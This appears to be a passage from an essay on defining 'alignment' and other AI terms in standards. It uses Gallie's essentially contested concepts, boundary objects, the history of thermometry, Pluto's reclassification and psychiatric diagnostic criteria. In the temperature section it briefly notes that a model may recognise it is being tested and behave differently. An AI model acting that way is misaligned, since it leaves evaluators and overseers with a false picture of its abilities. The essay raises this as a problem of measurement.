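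Gallie gave four conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must credit a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and the achievement must be open to unpredictable change. He added a fifth condition, that each side recognises that others contest its own use of the concept. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies the idea to medical education, where an accreditation body may have to define "competence" even though people who argue about it with evidence rarely come to agree.

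Alignment meets these conditions fairly well. Calling a system aligned is praise. Alignment has several parts, such as following instructions, being honest and avoiding harm, and people weigh them differently. New abilities will raise cases nobody has thought of. Researchers also know that others use the word differently. "Token" and "training compute", by contrast, are not terms of praise, and Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet the other conditions.

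Gallie himself raised an objection that is especially awkward for alignment, which is that the supporters may not be arguing about the same thing. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, the word "champions" covers two aims that need separate names. He answered that the teams count as contesting one championship if their styles all descend from an exemplar, an original team or tradition whose way of playing they all accept as the way to play the game. They disagree about which features of the exemplar mattered most.

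It is difficult to say what the exemplar for alignment would be. Supporters of democracy can point to traditions that they all claim to continue, but there is no AI system that everyone regards as the original case of alignment. A conscientious human assistant might serve as a rough model. If there is no exemplar, some of the disagreement about alignment is only ambiguity, which a committee could remove by using one term for systems whose outcomes people accept and another for systems that are trying to do what people want. The question of whose values should count would remain, and it looks much more like one of Gallie's endless disputes. A committee can't settle that question by rewording a definition, but it could state that the question is open.

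### How loose wording helps people cooperate

The best defence of loose wording is Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), which concludes from the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". The museum was founded in 1908, and its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment affects evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, university administrators, patrons and hired hands, most of whom had other interests. The museum succeeded even though the people involved never agreed on what the work was for.

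They explain the success partly by what they call boundary objects. Different groups can all use a species or the map of California, for example, because each is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and still recognisably the same from one group to another. A boundary object is loosely structured when groups share it and becomes more tightly structured when a single group works with it.

ISO's sentence on alignment might be a boundary object too. A bank could read "expectations" as what its customers have agreed to, while a laboratory reads it as what users want from a chatbot. Each could write a strict specification for its own purposes and still sit on the same committee and share tests. If the committee first had to decide whose values count, it might never publish anything. This is a strong reply to the argument about obscuring, since it shows that hidden disagreement can be harmless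 or even useful.

Star and Griesemer's explanation had two halves, loose objects and standard methods. Grinnell gave his collectors precise guidelines for collecting and describing specimens, so strict that later museum workers found them quaint and overly fussy, though the museum still taught them. A collector who had no interest in evolution, or who disagreed with Grinnell about what the specimens meant, could therefore still provide him with useful evidence if he recorded his specimens properly.

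The comparison supports loose wording when strict procedures accompany it, such as common reporting rules for red-teaming. The draft's two sentences on alignment include no such procedure. Unless another standard provides one, an engineer who reads that a system is aligned won't know how anyone checked.

### Whether research follows the definition

The third argument is about what happens after people start to use a definition:

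1. Researchers and developers get money, publications or legal relief for doing what an official definition counts.
2. People do more of what brings them these things and less of what doesn't.
3. What the definition counts differs from what the original question was about.
4. The definition therefore draws work away from the question.

The premises are plausible, but the effect might be tiny, or other incentives might outweigh it. Showing that a definition caused a change requires a comparison with what people would have done without it. Lane explains that this is hard for AI standards in general, because an evaluator would need measurements from before and after the standard appeared, a comparison group it did not affect, and a way to rule out other causes. She found that there was no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust.

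It would be hard to tell whether the definition of AI red-teaming in the October 2023 US executive order changed what testers did. A researcher could count how many published tests looked for bad answers to prompts and how many looked for ways to steal a model or tamper with its data. If the share of prompt tests rose after 2023, the definition might be the cause, but the share would probably have risen anyway, because ChatGPT had come out less than a year before the order and millions of people were typing prompts into it. Testers outside the United States would make a poor comparison group because they could read the order too.

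*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compares how AI researchers and policy documents define "artificial intelligence". It draws on two surveys of researchers in 2019 and an analysis of 40 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. It sorts definitions by whether they compare AI with humans or with an ideal of correct reasoning or effective action. In the second survey, which had 86 participants, about two thirds of the researchers preferred definitions based on an ideal, whereas 57% of the definitions in the policy documents emphasised a comparison with humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

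The researchers mostly agreed about particular technologies even without a definition. In the first survey, which had 98 participants, 93% at least somewhat agreed that the voice assistant Siri was based on AI, 80% agreed that cameras that read number plates were, and nobody agreed that binoculars were. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them much, with 60% agreeing that it was based on AI. People can evidently use a word in much the same way while defining it differently, so two written definitions may differ more than the way people use the word in practice.

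Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on humans would draw policymakers' attention to hypothetical future systems and away from ones already in use, such as software that compares faces with police photographs. They raised this as a possible effect but did not track what regulators or researchers did afterwards. The concern is also harder to apply now, because some systems that do a wide range of human tasks have since gone on sale. The study is good evidence that policy documents and researchers defined AI differently in 2019, but it gives no evidence that the policy definitions changed anybody's research.

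Companies' behaviour near a legal threshold would provide better evidence. Suppose that, without any law, about as many models would fall just below 10^25 operations as just above it. If 12 were just below and only 3 just above, that would suggest that providers were avoiding the threshold. However, the European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so providers might produce the same pattern by choosing low estimates for models they would have trained anyway. Records of chips and running times could help distinguish the two explanations.

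Even then, researchers would have shown only that the threshold affected model size. To show that it distorted the study of dangerous capabilities, they would also need evidence that people tested models below the threshold less than they otherwise would have. None of the studies discussed so far shows that an official definition changed which AI tests people ran, published or dropped.

A change in what people study isn't enough to show that a definition has distorted research, because every useful concept steers research. Biologists who adopted the technical concept of a fish presumably spent less time comparing whales with cod, and without shared categories researchers could hardly build on each other's work. A definition distorts research only when it draws work away from the original question. One way to tell whether this has happened is to look at how researchers respond when findings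 start to count against the definition. They may revise it, ignore it or carry on as though it must be right, and other sciences have examples of all three.

### Temperature

Carnap used temperature as an example of a concept that became more exact in stages, from "warm" to "warmer than" to a number of degrees. The last stage is difficult because thermometers can disagree. Suppose a glassmaker fills one tube with mercury and another with alcohol, marks each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between into 100 equal parts. In a lukewarm bath, the mercury might stand at 50 and the alcohol at 44. At least one of the liquids does not expand evenly as it gets warmer. To find out which, she would need to measure the bath's real temperature with a thermometer she already trusted.

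Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists got out of this circle. They used rough instruments to learn about heat, then used what they had learned to build better ones. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so it no longer depended on any particular substance. He and James Joule did experiments on gases that helped connect the theory to real thermometers. At each step, scientists could change the definition because of what they had learned using the previous one.

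This history is the most encouraging for AI testing because it shows that researchers can start measuring capability before they have a correct definition of it. They could also use Regnault's approach by building two tests of the same supposed ability, following the same rules but using different questions. If the two tests rank models differently, researchers can tell that something is wrong with the tests without knowing the models' true abilities.

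Regnault had an easier task, however, because water boiled in his day much as it had a century earlier, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Unlike water, a model may also have seen the test questions in training, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Different AI tests could therefore agree closely because they share the same fault.

### The vote on "planet"

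In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted in Prague on what counts as a planet in the Solar System. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a dwarf planet. Astronomers needed a decision because they had recently found Eris, which seemed to be larger than Pluto, and had to classify it.

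Chalmers uses "Pluto is a planet" as an example of a sentence people may dispute without disagreeing about Pluto. The voters could agree about its size, shape and orbit. If they couldn't use the word "planet", they would mostly be left disagreeing about language, for instance about whether to respect tradition or to use whichever classification is most useful to science. The vote settled the official use of the word but not which classification is more useful, and some planetary scientists, who care more about a body's geology than about its neighbours, still call Pluto a planet.

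There is little sign that the vote harmed the study of Pluto. NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, launched seven months before the vote, flew past Pluto in 2015 and found mountains of ice. Scientists who disliked the definition could ignore it and study the same object.

Disputes over who counts as a red team resemble the dispute over Pluto, because a committee can choose a meaning and testers who dislike it can keep testing as before. The official categories of AI models are less like the category of planets, because money and legal duties depend on them and a company can change a training run to keep its model out of a category. The resolution on planets required a "cleared" orbit but set no number for how empty it must be, much as the AI Act sets none for how many tasks make a model general. Astronomers could leave that vague because the eight planets are all far from the borderline. AI models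 are spread much more evenly, and new ones keep appearing in the gaps.

### Psychiatric diagnoses

In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association published a new edition of its diagnostic manual with explicit criteria for each disorder. One purpose was for two doctors to give the same patient the same diagnosis. In recent editions, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms over the same two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure.

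These criteria are exact, but they cover a mixed group. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms, and the 227 that include at least one of the two required ones all count as major depression. Two patients can have the same diagnosis and share only one symptom. That may be acceptable for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it is more of a problem for a scientist looking for the cause of depression, because there may be several causes.

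Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010) that researchers had come to treat the diagnostic manual's categories as real kinds, although they were meant to be provisional. In his account, people who wanted grants, publications or approval for a drug had good reason to organise their studies by these categories. Such studies were unlikely to reveal that a category was badly drawn, because they left out the patients who didn't fit it. Around the same time, the institute began a programme to encourage research on things such as fear and memory across diagnoses.

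Of the three histories, this is the clearest case in which a definition seems to have distorted research. Hyman was in a position to know how funding worked, and he described a believable mechanism. But he gave an expert's account of a whole field, and it is hard to know what psychiatrists would have discovered with other categories. The manual also did some good, because without common criteria researchers could not have been sure they were studying similar patients.

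AI testing shares the features that worried Hyman. A benchmark, like a list of symptoms, is an operational definition that different people can apply in the same way. Regulators, customers and journals may all come to ask for the same scores. If a law required tests for four kinds of danger, a developer might never fund a study that could reveal a fifth, and the lack of findings would then look like evidence that there were only four.

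The AI categories are much newer, and fewer institutions depend on them. By the time Hyman wrote, hospitals, insurers and courts had used the manual's diagnoses for decades, and changing them would have disrupted patients' care. An AI regulator can still change its requirements with fairly little disruption. It could, for example, accept the standard tests and also require each provider to spend part of its testing budget looking for harms that the official list leaves out.
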